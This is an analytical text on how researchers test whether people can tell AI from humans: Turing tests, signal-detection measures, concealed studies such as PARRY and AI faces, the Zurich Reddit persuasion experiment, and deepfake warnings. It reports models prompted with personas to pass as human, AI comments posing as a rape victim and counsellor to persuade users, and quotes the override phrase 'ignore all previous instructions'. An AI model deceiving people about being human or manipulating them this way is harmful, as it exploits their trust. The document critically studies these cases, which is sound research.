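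Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a more controlled experiment with paid participants from the website Prolific. Each interrogator played once, so nobody could learn the proportion of AIs from earlier games. The researchers randomly assigned interrogators to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%, and the researchers concluded that interrogators were no better than chance at identifying it.

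However, interrogators judged the real humans to be human 67% of the time, which was significantly more often. For GPT-4 the hit rate is 0.46 and the false alarm rate is 0.33, so

d' = z(0.46) − z(0.33) = −0.10 + 0.44 = 0.34

c = −[z(0.46) + z(0.33)] / 2 = −[−0.10 − 0.44] / 2 = 0.27

Judges distinguished GPT-4 from humans weakly but better than chance, contrary to the paper's title. A pass rate near 50% would mean zero discrimination only if humans also passed about 50% of the time. Human witnesses passed 67% of the time, so GPT-4 would have had to reach the same rate. In their 2023 paper, Jones and Bergen had described matching the human pass rate as a more stringent test.

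The positive c could suggest that interrogators were reluctant to say "AI", but the other two programs complicate this.

| Witness | Judged human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.34 | +0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 1.21 | −0.17 |
| Human | 67% | | |

Interrogators did not know which program they might face, so they could not have prepared a different cut-off for each. If they all used the same one, the human pass rate places it 0.44 standard deviations to the right of the centre of the human curve. But c is measured from the midpoint between the human and AI curves, and ELIZA's curve is so far to the right that this midpoint lies to the right of the cut-off, which makes c negative. The sign of c in this test therefore reflects the programs more than the interrogators' attitude to AI.

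How often the interrogators said "AI" is a better clue to what they expected. The instructions said they would be matched at random with a human or an AI, which many people would take to mean even chances. But 301 of the 402 witnesses, or 75%, were AIs, because three of the four groups of interrogators talked to an AI. Interrogators answered "AI" in about 52% of games. They were right about 60% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had called every witness an AI. Their verdicts fit an expectation of even chances, although Jones and Bergen did not ask them what they expected.

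In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an extended version of the paper, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with undergraduates. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, passed 77% of the time with the same prompt, compared with 54% in the original, but the students also judged only 71% of the humans to be human. The two rates give a d' of −0.19 and a c of 0.65. GPT-4o played only 63 games, so the true d' could well be zero. These results are much stronger evidence than the original ones that people could not tell the AI from a human, but seeing this requires the human pass rate as well as the AI's.

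### One human and one machine

Jones and Bergen returned to the three-party format in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), testing 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego in one experiment and 158 people from Prolific in another. Their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) reports both experiments and a third, longer one. The interrogators knew that one witness was a human and the other an AI, as Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

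Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with two witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Participants didn't learn after a round whether they had been right. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA. They told all three language models, in a basic prompt, that the models were taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human. The prompt also contained the game's instructions, recent news and facts that human participants would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the university's psychology courses. The researchers also tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with a longer prompt that added the persona of an introverted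 young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona prompt because it did best of five in an exploratory study.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI as the human. The last column converts the overall share to d' using the forced-choice formula, so GPT-4.5's 73% becomes √2 × z(0.27), or −0.87.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall | d' |
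|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.14 |

ELIZA served as a check on whether the interrogators were paying attention. If they had chosen at random, every program would have won about half its games, but ELIZA won significantly fewer than half in both groups. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half in both, which random guessing can't explain either, since it would move the win rate towards 50%.

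Interrogators who knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were not more accurate. The most common approach was small talk, used in 61% of games, while only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The few interrogators who typed something bizarre, or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", were right most often. They may have been more skilful interrogators, so their results don't show that these tricks work.

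### What knowing the number of machines settles

Jones and Bergen give several reasons for preferring three-party Turing tests to two-party ones. One is that the interrogator has the right base rate, knowing that one witness is human and the other is a machine, whereas in a two-party test a person could wrongly judge every witness to be human, or every witness to be a machine. Another is that the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person instead of a mental picture of one. They conclude that a machine that does well in a two-party test may only be easy to mistake for a human, but one that wins half of its three-party games is indistinguishable from a human.

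The argument about the base rate is sound. The undergraduates could accept 77% of GPT-4o's games and 71% of the human ones because nothing limited how often they said "human". In the three-party test, accepting the AI means rejecting the person, so the two pass rates always add to 100%. The three-party test also rules out the 2024 experiment's mismatch between a vague instruction and a share of 75%.

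An interrogator who knows that exactly one witness is a machine must still decide which one, and that requires some idea of how machines write. That idea can mislead, as it did when some interrogators in this position chose ELIZA as the human because they expected a machine to be polite and ELIZA's replies seemed rude. Their reasons included "they were sarcastic" and "I don't think AI would be so rude".

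GPT-4.5's d' of −0.87 supports the same conclusion. A bias towards answering "AI" can't make d' negative, so the human witnesses must have shown more of whatever the interrogators took for signs of a machine. Jones and Bergen similarly write that the test measures how closely a witness fits the interrogator's "internal model" of humanlikeness, or how far the witness departs from the interrogator's model of AI. They add that results may change quickly as people's expectations change.

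The effect of the persona is the best evidence of what the interrogators expected. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it, and d' fell from 0.51 to −0.87. The interrogators knew in both cases that they were facing one machine, and the persona mainly changed the model's manner. The interrogators' most common reasons also concerned linguistic style, such as a typing error or more "humanly" language, which suggests that many of them expected a machine to write correctly and formally.

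Jones and Bergen nevertheless argue that superficial tricks can't account for the successes, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This doesn't follow if the interrogators share a mistaken belief about machines. If most of them think that an AI never uses slang, a program can beat many real people who happen to write in full sentences just by using it, which is still a superficial trick. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. That experiment would show how much of the 73% came from the persona alone.

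Seeing a real person alongside the machine helps the interrogator less than it might seem to. The interrogator can notice, for example, that one witness writes in lower case and the other uses full stops, but still has to know which habit belongs to the machine. Interrogators got no feedback at the end of each round from which to learn this.

Winning half its games also doesn't show that a machine is indistinguishable from a human. For example, half the interrogators might take slang as a sign of a human and choose a slangy AI 80% of the time, while the other half take it as a sign of a machine and choose that AI 20% of the time. The AI would win 50% overall, even though every interrogator could detect a difference between the witnesses. LLaMa's 56% win rate is an average of 45% among the undergraduates and 65% on Prolific. It is hard to establish whether individuals differed in the same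 way, because each interrogator met LLaMa with its persona only once.

A win rate far above 50% means that the machine and the humans were distinguishable. Reversing all the interrogators' verdicts on GPT-4.5 with the persona would have given the right answer 73% of the time, so the conversations contained usable evidence. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this oddity but reply that real people also differ in how human they seem to others. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 is convincing, but it does not show that GPT-4.5 is undetectable.

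Expectations about people also matter. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants against every program, perhaps because they could ask about campus slang or where to have lunch and knew what a fellow student should answer. But they still judged GPT-4.5 with its persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human in 69% of games.

Finally, the three-party test fixes the share of machines at one half, but that share varies outside the laboratory. The test's d' of −0.87 isn't enough to predict how often people would accept GPT-4.5 as human if they judged it on its own, because that also depends on their criterion, or how far they lean towards answering "human" or "AI". With no lean, they would accept GPT-4.5 67% of the time and a real person 33% of the time. With a strong lean towards "human" (a c of 1), the figures would be 92% and 71%, and with an equally strong lean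 towards "AI" they would be 29% and 8%.

### More time, and a test with the opposite result

Jones and Bergen ran their third experiment with a fixed length of 15 minutes because five minutes is short for two conversations at once. It involved 205 people from Prolific and 396 games, with a median of 44 messages per game. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, which was only just significantly above half after a statistical correction. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

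The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% could be due to the longer conversations or to the change of model. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison, because Prolific participants judged each at both lengths. LLaMa fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the extra time helped interrogators a little, though they still could not reliably pick out either language model.

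Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and obtained a very different result. Their interrogators identified the computer in 36 of 37 games, which gives a d' of about 2.7. The participants were members of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In the laboratory, each interrogator chatted on two laptops, one connected to a person and the other to OpenAI's older GPT-4-Turbo. As in Jones and Bergen's three-party test, interrogators knew that exactly one was a machine. They gave their verdict by sticking notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the laptops, a step they had rehearsed beforehand.

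The researchers also staged Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, with notes marked "Man" and "Woman". Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is not significantly different from chance. By Turing's standard, which compares the interrogator's errors in the two games, GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin. The contrast also shows that knowing there is one partner of each kind does little to help an interrogator who can't tell them apart.

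Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other studies found that machines passed. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer. Game length did not predict whether the verdict was correct, but interrogators made only one error in the computer games, so there was little chance of detecting a relationship. In the five-minute games, interrogators still picked out GPT-4o 79% of the time when it had only the basic prompt, so five minutes was usually enough to catch a poorly disguised model.

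The prompts are at least as plausible an explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer "in formal language" in up to two sentences, make frequent grammatical errors and rarely ask questions. Formal answers are close to what many people expect from a machine, an impression that Jones and Bergen's persona avoided. Jones and Bergen's prompt also supplied recent news and local facts. GPT-4-Turbo had to pass as a Canterbury student to people from the same university, but its prompt contained nothing about the university beyond its name and location.

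Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier three-party test with a similar outcome, in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. Neither test used a persona like the one that took GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73%, so neither shows how well its interrogators would have done against a model that wrote the way they expected a person to write. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of machines passing the Turing test are premature. Their experiment supports this for GPT-4-Turbo with their prompt, but it can't refute results from newer models with a more convincing persona.

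## Studies that conceal the possibility of a machine

Every interrogator in the Turing tests above knew that a machine might be answering. People reading a message or looking at a profile picture seldom get such a warning, so some researchers use a **concealed design**, in which they don't tell participants until afterwards that AI may have been present.

A concealed test shows whether the output makes people suspect a machine when nobody has raised the idea, while an informed test shows whether people can detect a machine when they are looking for one. Concealed tests are usually easier for a machine to pass, because participants who aren't thinking about AI may miss the clues. Researchers also learn less from each participant, because nobody has to choose between "AI" and "human". Without those choices there are no hits or false alarms, so researchers can calculate the share of people who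 became suspicious but not d' or a criterion.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. It classified each of the interviewer's typed sentences as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, adjusted variables called fear, anger and mistrust, and chose a reply from prepared lists.

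The team first reported a test of the program, PARRY, in November 1971, in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, by Colby, Hilf and colleagues. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) gives a fuller account. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype: a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia, and PARRY. The researchers said that the teletype was meant to remove cues such as tone of voice, and revealed only after both interviews that one patient might be a program. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...?*, explain that they wanted to avoid "irrelevant questions". The interviewers had to rate how paranoid each reply was, from 0 to 9, and give their reasons aloud, but nobody asked them whether either patient was a machine.

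The concealment was imperfect. The interviewers knew that a computer was relaying the messages, and Colby writes that some "naturally" suspected it was doing more than that, though he doesn't say how many. Small typing errors could confuse PARRY and expose it as a program, so a colleague retyped any misspelt question before PARRY received it.

The interviewers' recorded comments show how a clinical setting can make a machine's failings look like symptoms. When PARRY answered a question with another question, one psychiatrist called this evasiveness and said it was common in paranoia. When PARRY gave an irrelevant answer, the same psychiatrist suggested that the patient had become too defensive to reply directly. Another psychiatrist said that a real patient seemed "somewhat like a put-on". Odd replies were weak evidence of a machine because PARRY's persona, like Eugene Goostman's, could account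 for them.

The team then sent transcripts to 105 psychiatrists, again without mentioning a program, and 33 returned usable ratings. They and the interviewers made 41 comparisons between PARRY and a paranoid patient. Six were ties, and they rated PARRY as more paranoid in 15 of the other 35. Transcripts from patients who were not paranoid received ratings of almost zero, so the teletype alone did not make people seem paranoid. But the split was nearly even partly because it combined results for two versions of the program. Psychiatrists rated the strong version, which had delusions about the Mafia, as more paranoid than the patients, and the weak version as less so. These ratings concern how paranoid PARRY seemed, and a psychiatrist could have given the same ratings while being sure that it was a machine.

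Colby and Hilf asked different people to identify the machine. They sent 100 psychiatrists a pair of transcripts and told them that one came from a program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists who answered the same question. Both results are close to chance, but the samples are small enough that the psychiatrists' true accuracy could have been as high as 66%, a d' of about 0.6.

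These judges were informed, but they read transcripts of interviews by people who were not. The interviewers had no reason to ask questions designed to expose a program, and the transcripts contained none. Colby and Hilf themselves expected their 1971 model to fail if informed experts conducted the interviews.

The researchers also tested a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with a patient's, 34 correctly identified the program. *Validation* sensibly concludes that a test is weak if such a poor model can pass it. Yet when psychiatrists rated the same transcripts for specific qualities, they scored the random version higher than the patients for bizarreness, disordered thought and failure to understand language. They noticed that something was wrong but evidently did not take it as a sign of a machine.

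In a later study, published in 1979, Colby and colleagues used interviewers who knew they might be talking to a program. Rapp (1990), in *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test*, summarises Colby's later account of it. Ten psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY, a few days apart, for 30 to 60 minutes. After every exchange, they judged whether they were talking to a person or to PARRY and rated their confidence. Five of the ten correctly identified the program.

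That study is the closest to a Turing test, and the only one of these in which the questioners knew they were looking for a machine. Its result seems to contradict Colby and Hilf's prediction, but the program may have improved since 1971, and ten judges are very few. If five out of ten are right, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The psychiatrists were also conducting a diagnostic interview, which may have kept their questions on topics that PARRY could handle. Rapp quotes an exchange in which someone asked PARRY how it would pay for rent and food outside the hospital, and it replied that it was about eight o'clock.

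| Participants | Knew a program was involved? | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 psychiatrists, interviewing | Not until afterwards | Rate paranoia | PARRY more paranoid in 15 of 35 untied comparisons (both groups together) |
| 33 psychiatrists, reading | Not until afterwards | Rate paranoia | As above |
| 41 psychiatrists, reading | Yes | Identify the program | 21 right |
| 67 computer scientists, reading | Yes | Identify the program | 32 right |
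| 69 psychiatrists, reading random replies | Yes | Identify the program | 34 right |
| 10 psychiatrists, interviewing (1979) | Yes | Decide: person or PARRY | 5 right |

Popular accounts often merge these studies. Neither the interviewers nor the 33 readers were asked to identify the program, but in a version that History of Information repeats, they all tried to, and psychiatrists succeeded 48% of the time. The 48% is the computer scientists' score, and the psychiatrists who did try to identify the program scored 51%. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *How to Use and How Not to Use Turing-Like Tests*, state that the original interviewers did not know about the simulation and did not have to pick it out. The merged version greatly exaggerates PARRY's success because it implies that psychiatrists tried to detect a machine by questioning the program and failed.

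### Faces that people judged, and faces that they only rated

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, used the same 200 portraits of white faces in an informed and a concealed experiment. Half were photographs, and half came from StyleGAN2, the predecessor of the generator in Gray and colleagues' study. In the informed experiment, 124 people each classified 100 faces as human or computer-generated. They judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. The average d' was −0.49. People who misjudged more AI faces tended to be more confident.

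In the concealed experiment, another 610 people rated each of the same faces for a single quality, such as how memorable, attractive or well-proportioned it was. The researchers did not mention AI. They excluded a further 44 people, about 7%, from the analysis because they had guessed that AI faces were present.

The purpose was to learn how the faces looked to people who were not trying to spot fakes. Raters who knew about the AI faces might have searched for flaws or given lower scores to any face they suspected. Unaware that some faces were AI-made, the raters gave those faces an average of 71 out of 100 for proportion, against 50 for the real ones. They also found the AI faces less distinctive (40 against 53) and less memorable (44 against 55). A machine-learning model could classify the faces as AI or human with 94% accuracy from the ratings alone, although it used average ratings from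 about 20 or more people per face, which no single viewer has.

Together, the two experiments show that the informed judges were wrong about what AI faces look like. People who were not thinking about AI still rated the AI faces as better proportioned, so the difference was easy to see, but the informed judges took good proportions as a sign of a real person. The evidence is clearer because different people did the judging and the rating. Someone who has just called a face human may then rate it more favourably.

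The concealed experiment also gives a rough idea of how often people suspect such faces when nobody has mentioned AI. Half of the 100 portraits were artificial, but most participants did not guess that any were. This is compatible with the result from informed participants but doesn't follow from it, because a person may never think of AI while rating faces, yet call a third of the AI faces fake when asked.

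### How suspicion checks can mislead

Miller and colleagues found the 44 with a suspicion check, a question researchers ask before they explain the study, to find out who guessed what it concealed. Researchers often exclude the people who guessed because they are no longer unaware. This can bias the result, because the AI output itself may have made them suspicious.

Suppose 100 people read a letter by an AI, another 100 read one by a person, and all of them rate their trust in the writer from 0 to 10. Twenty readers of the AI letter suspect a machine and give the writer a 3, while everyone else in both groups gives a 6. The AI letter averages 5.4 and the human letter averages 6. If the researcher excludes the twenty, both letters average 6, and readers appear to trust the AI as much as the person, though this is true only of those who did not suspect a machine.

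Exclusion can also make the two groups less comparable. If careful readers are the most likely to recognise the AI letter, removing those who do leaves a less careful group, while the human-letter group keeps all its careful readers. Any difference between the groups might then be due to care rather than to AI. A researcher can reveal both problems by reporting how many people guessed in each group and giving the results with and without them.

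The face study was less vulnerable to these problems, because each person rated both real and AI faces. It also excluded only 44 people. If they were spread evenly over the different ratings and had scored AI faces 20 points differently from everyone else, including them would have moved the averages by only about 1.3 points. The differences in proportion, distinctiveness and memorability were much larger, between 11 and 21 points.

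The 44 may not be everyone who suspected AI. A supplement by Miller and colleagues lists 356 exclusions from the concealed experiment but gives only one reason for each person, so some of the 75 who did not finish, or the 54 who failed the last attention check, may have suspected AI as well. The suspicion check also asked whether anything had been unusual, and someone who thought a few faces were artificial might not have considered that unusual in 2023.

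Asking directly whether any of the faces seemed artificial would have identified such people, but it would also have given others the idea. A participant who had never thought about AI might remember a strange ear and sincerely report having been suspicious. Others might say yes because they don't want to seem gullible, or no because they fear losing their payment. Even asking about "anything unusual" suggests that there was something to notice. A common compromise is to start with an open question and then ask more specific ones, recording each answer before showing the next question.

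The timing of a suspicion check can also cause problems. Asking participants halfway through a study whether they suspected AI alerts them to the possibility, so any later responses come from informed participants. If the researcher explains the study before asking, hindsight will affect the answers. If the researcher asks days later, participants may have forgotten a passing doubt.

A suspicion check is in effect a detector, and it can produce false alarms. Researchers can measure these by asking the same question of people who saw only human-made material. If 30% of people report suspicion after meeting an AI and 25% report it without meeting one, the AI accounts for only about 5 of the 30 percentage points. The unwarned part of the deepfake study had such a comparison group, but the PARRY study did not, since all eight interviewers had met the program.

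### The ethical argument, and the Reddit experiment

Concealment also needs a moral defence. The usual one assumes that researchers must hide the AI to see how people behave when they don't expect one, and that participants can consent only to what they know about. It also assumes that debriefing participants afterwards, by telling them what was hidden and why, can make up for the missing consent.

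Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how a team at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the team posted more than a thousand comments.

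According to a draft of the findings quoted by iAfrica, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The lack of complaints is weak evidence that users suspected nothing, because they may hesitate to accuse a stranger of being a bot on a forum whose rules are meant to keep discussion civil. Team members also reviewed every comment before posting it, so the findings are about AI under human supervision.

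The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). This is plausible for the users, since labeling each comment would have turned the experiment into a study of how people respond to known AI. It does not explain why the researchers did not tell the moderators, whose permission they could have requested without informing the users. The moderators said they would have refused, which would have stopped the study, but a likely refusal is not a scientific reason for concealment.

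Hiding the AI didn't require the false identities either. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The more a study resembles real manipulation, the more reason people have to want a say in whether they take part, even if a realistic study has to tell the lies that real propagandists tell.

The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on people who had not consented. This method is only a partial substitute, because it can't show whether the person who posted an opinion would have changed it, but it would have allowed some research on persuasion without the experiment.

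The Zurich experiment differs from the earlier ones most in its lack of consent. PARRY's interviewers volunteered to interview patients by teletype, and Miller and colleagues' participants agreed to rate faces. In each case the researchers withheld one fact from people who knew they were in a study. The Reddit users did not know there was a study, so they could not decline to take part. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In their instructions to the AI, the researchers also falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent.

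The forum's rules make this worse because they prohibited undisclosed AI comments, which gave users good reason to expect that they were talking to people. The researchers therefore relied on users' low prior expectation of AI comments, which the moderators had worked to justify.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the social importance of the subject made the study "crucial". The university likewise replied to the moderators' complaint that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Both are arguments for proceeding without consent, and a claim that a study is important enough for that needs a strong independent review. The ethics committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's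 decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The principal investigator later received a formal warning.

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, and BGR reports that they hoped to start a "debrief" with the community. In a laboratory, a researcher can explain the study to each participant and offer to delete the data, but nobody can find everyone who read a comment on a public forum and left. A reader who changed their mind because of a survivor's story may never learn that it was invented.

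Participants who do find out may lose trust in the forum. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people there would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Telling them about the study raises their prior expectation of AI in every later conversation there, including those between people.

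The researchers eventually decided not to publish. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias later wrote that the experiment was unethical beyond question, but they also argued for better experiments. The traditional defence of concealment can support such experiments if participants have consented and the researchers can reach them all afterwards. It works reasonably well for the face study, in which participants who learned the truth had only rated some artificial portraits. The debriefing on Reddit had far more to repair and could not reach everyone who needed it.

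### Each participant can be unaware only once

A debriefing, or even a suspicion check that mentions AI, permanently changes what a participant knows. This limits studies that compare the same person's behaviour with and without a warning. Suppose a volunteer rates 50 online posts, learns that some were made by AI and then rates 50 more. If her ratings fall, the cause could be the new information, boredom or practice.

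Researchers normally deal with such effects by having half the participants do the two parts in the opposite order. That is impossible here because participants who have been warned can't become unaware again. One remedy is to add a group that stays unaware throughout and compare the two groups' ratings of the last 50 posts. Another is to use separate groups for the aware and unaware conditions from the start. This needs more participants because differences between individuals add noise that a comparison within one person would remove.

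In a concealed study, each participant can also be asked only once whether they suspected a machine, so a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how common suspicion is. If none of PARRY's eight interviewers had been suspicious, the true rate of suspicion among psychiatrists could still have been as high as 31%. Concealed studies of romance scams and impersonation have the same limit, even when each participant exchanges many messages with the AI.

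People who regularly take part in online experiments may remember an earlier study's debriefing and suspect AI from the start. Researchers can ask about such experience, but only at the end, because asking beforehand would raise the possibility they are trying to hide.

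## What warnings and stated proportions change

A warning about AI can lead judges to catch more of it without making them any better at telling it from human work, because the warning may only make them more willing to call things AI. Researchers can separate the two effects if they warn some judges and not others, show both groups human and AI work, and ask everyone the same question. Some of the best-known experiments leave out one of these steps.

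### One deepfake among five videos

For *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,093 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups. Everyone first watched a one-minute interview with the actor Tom Cruise, to learn how he looks and speaks, and then five more videos of him. The first group saw five authentic videos. The second saw four of these and a high-quality deepfake by the visual effects artist Chris Ume, shown fourth. Neither group received a warning, and the researchers asked both afterwards whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. The third group saw the same five videos as the second, but the researchers first explained what deepfakes are and said that "at least one" of the five was a deepfake, then asked which video or videos were fake.

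After excluding 13 people who had seen the deepfake before, the researchers had groups of 361, 354 and 365 people. Without a warning, 34.1% of those who saw only authentic videos reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake. The deepfake made no detectable difference, although an increase of about five percentage points could have gone undetected in groups this small. When asked which video had seemed odd, people in both groups most often named the second, which was authentic. Those who had seen the deepfake named it next most often, so it may have looked strange to a few of them.

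People who already knew about deepfakes were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, and younger people were also more likely to do so. But neither group was significantly better at telling whether a deepfake was present.

In the warned group, 45% picked more than one video and 55% picked just one. Of those who picked one, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the 20% expected from random choices. This means 21.6% of the whole warned group picked only the deepfake. That result is better than it sounds, because it counts only people who classified all five videos correctly. A person would need to be right about 74% of the time on each video to get all five right that often, assuming equal accuracy across videos and independent errors.

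The difference between 32.9% without a warning and 21.6% with one doesn't show that the warning made people worse at detection, because the two groups answered different questions. An unwarned person counted as noticing something if they reported anything odd in any video, such as an awkward cut or a strange joke, even if they didn't suspect a fake. A warned person had to name the deepfake and no other video. Someone who had doubts about the deepfake and one authentic video would have counted as noticing something in the unwarned group, but as wrong in the warned group.

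The experiment also lacked a warned group that saw only authentic videos, which would have shown how often warned people report fakes when there are none. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning made people suspicious of authentic videos, since so many picked more than one video. That is plausible, but people could also have picked several because of the words "at least one", and nobody without a warning answered the same question.

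### A Bayesian model of warnings

Lewis and colleagues also set out a simple model of what a warning can do. If H and F are a viewer's hit and false alarm rates for fake videos, and π is the viewer's prior probability that a video is fake, then

P(fake | judged fake) = Hπ / [Hπ + F(1 − π)]

This is the formula for positive predictive value, with the viewer's expectation, π, in place of the base rate. It gives the confidence that a viewer should have in a verdict of "fake". That confidence matches the share of such verdicts that are right only if π matches the base rate. When H equals F, the verdict carries no information and the formula reduces to π. A warning makes a verdict of "fake" more trustworthy if it raises only H, and less trustworthy if it raises only F. Lewis and colleagues conclude that a warning that raises both could have either effect.

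A warning that only lowers a viewer's criterion leads her to catch more fakes but also to suspect more authentic videos. If one video in five is fake, a viewer with a d' of 1 and a criterion of 0.5 catches 50% of the fakes and wrongly suspects 16% of the authentic videos, so 44% of her suspicions are right. If a warning lowers her criterion to −0.5, she catches 84% of the fakes but suspects 50% of the authentic videos, and only 30% of her suspicions are right. Whether the warning has helped her depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

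In the model, the warning changes H and F while π stays fixed. But a statement that at least one of five videos is fake is also information about π. Suppose a viewer gives each video a 1% chance of being fake, independently of the others. If she believes the statement, she should raise this to about 20%. A viewer who starts at 10% should go up to 24%, and one who starts at 50% should barely move, to 52%. A higher expectation lowers the best cut-off, which is one way a warning can raise both H and F.

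### General warnings about deepfakes

A general warning states that deepfakes exist without claiming that any particular video is one. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested such a warning with the comparison groups that the Tom Cruise experiment lacked. They filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They made a deepfake version by laying a computer-generated copy of the actor's own face over the original.

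Each of 1,396 people watched either the real video or the deepfake. For half of them, a message above the video warned that computers can now make people "appear to say things they've never said". Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the warning made people more suspicious without detectably helping them tell the two apart. Among those who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the share who agreed that it was one from 24.2% to 35.4%. If the researchers had tested only the deepfake, they might have mistaken this for better detection.

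Only traces left by the software distinguished the two versions in the experiment, and people could not tell them apart even without the warning. A reminder to be careful can't help much when people cannot see the difference, but it might help with a cruder fake.

In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched genuine footage from 2002 in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the average rating by 0.26 points. It also led some people to disregard accurate information, as the share who later said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points.

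These people may have been responding rationally. Anyone who had never heard of deepfakes had good reason to become less certain about video in general. A warning directly above a video also seems to be about that video, since there is little other reason to put it there. Ternovski and colleagues point out that people usually hear about deepfakes from the news, often long before they see a video that might be one, and that the effect may fade in the meantime.

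Telling people how to detect deepfakes, rather than only warning them that deepfakes exist, has had mixed results. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) gave three groups different kinds of assistance and a fourth group none. The 280 participants were right about 62% of the faces, and none of the assistance significantly improved accuracy. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, found that listening to examples of fake speech beforehand improved detection only slightly. But in an article in The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. A higher hit rate would support that conclusion only if the false alarm rate had not also risen.

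### Expecting a fake while looking, or only while answering

A warning could also improve discrimination by changing where people look. In *Can You Tell Real from Fake Face Images?*, Bozkir, Riedmiller and colleagues (2024) recorded people's eye movements and their accounts of their judgments. Leading people to expect synthetic faces changed how they looked at the pictures and improved some of their classifications.

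*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* warns that a long look at one part of a picture may mean either that the viewer has found a flaw or that they are unsure. The 23 experiments in that review had 778 participants in total, an average of about 34 each, so small improvements in discrimination would be hard to establish.

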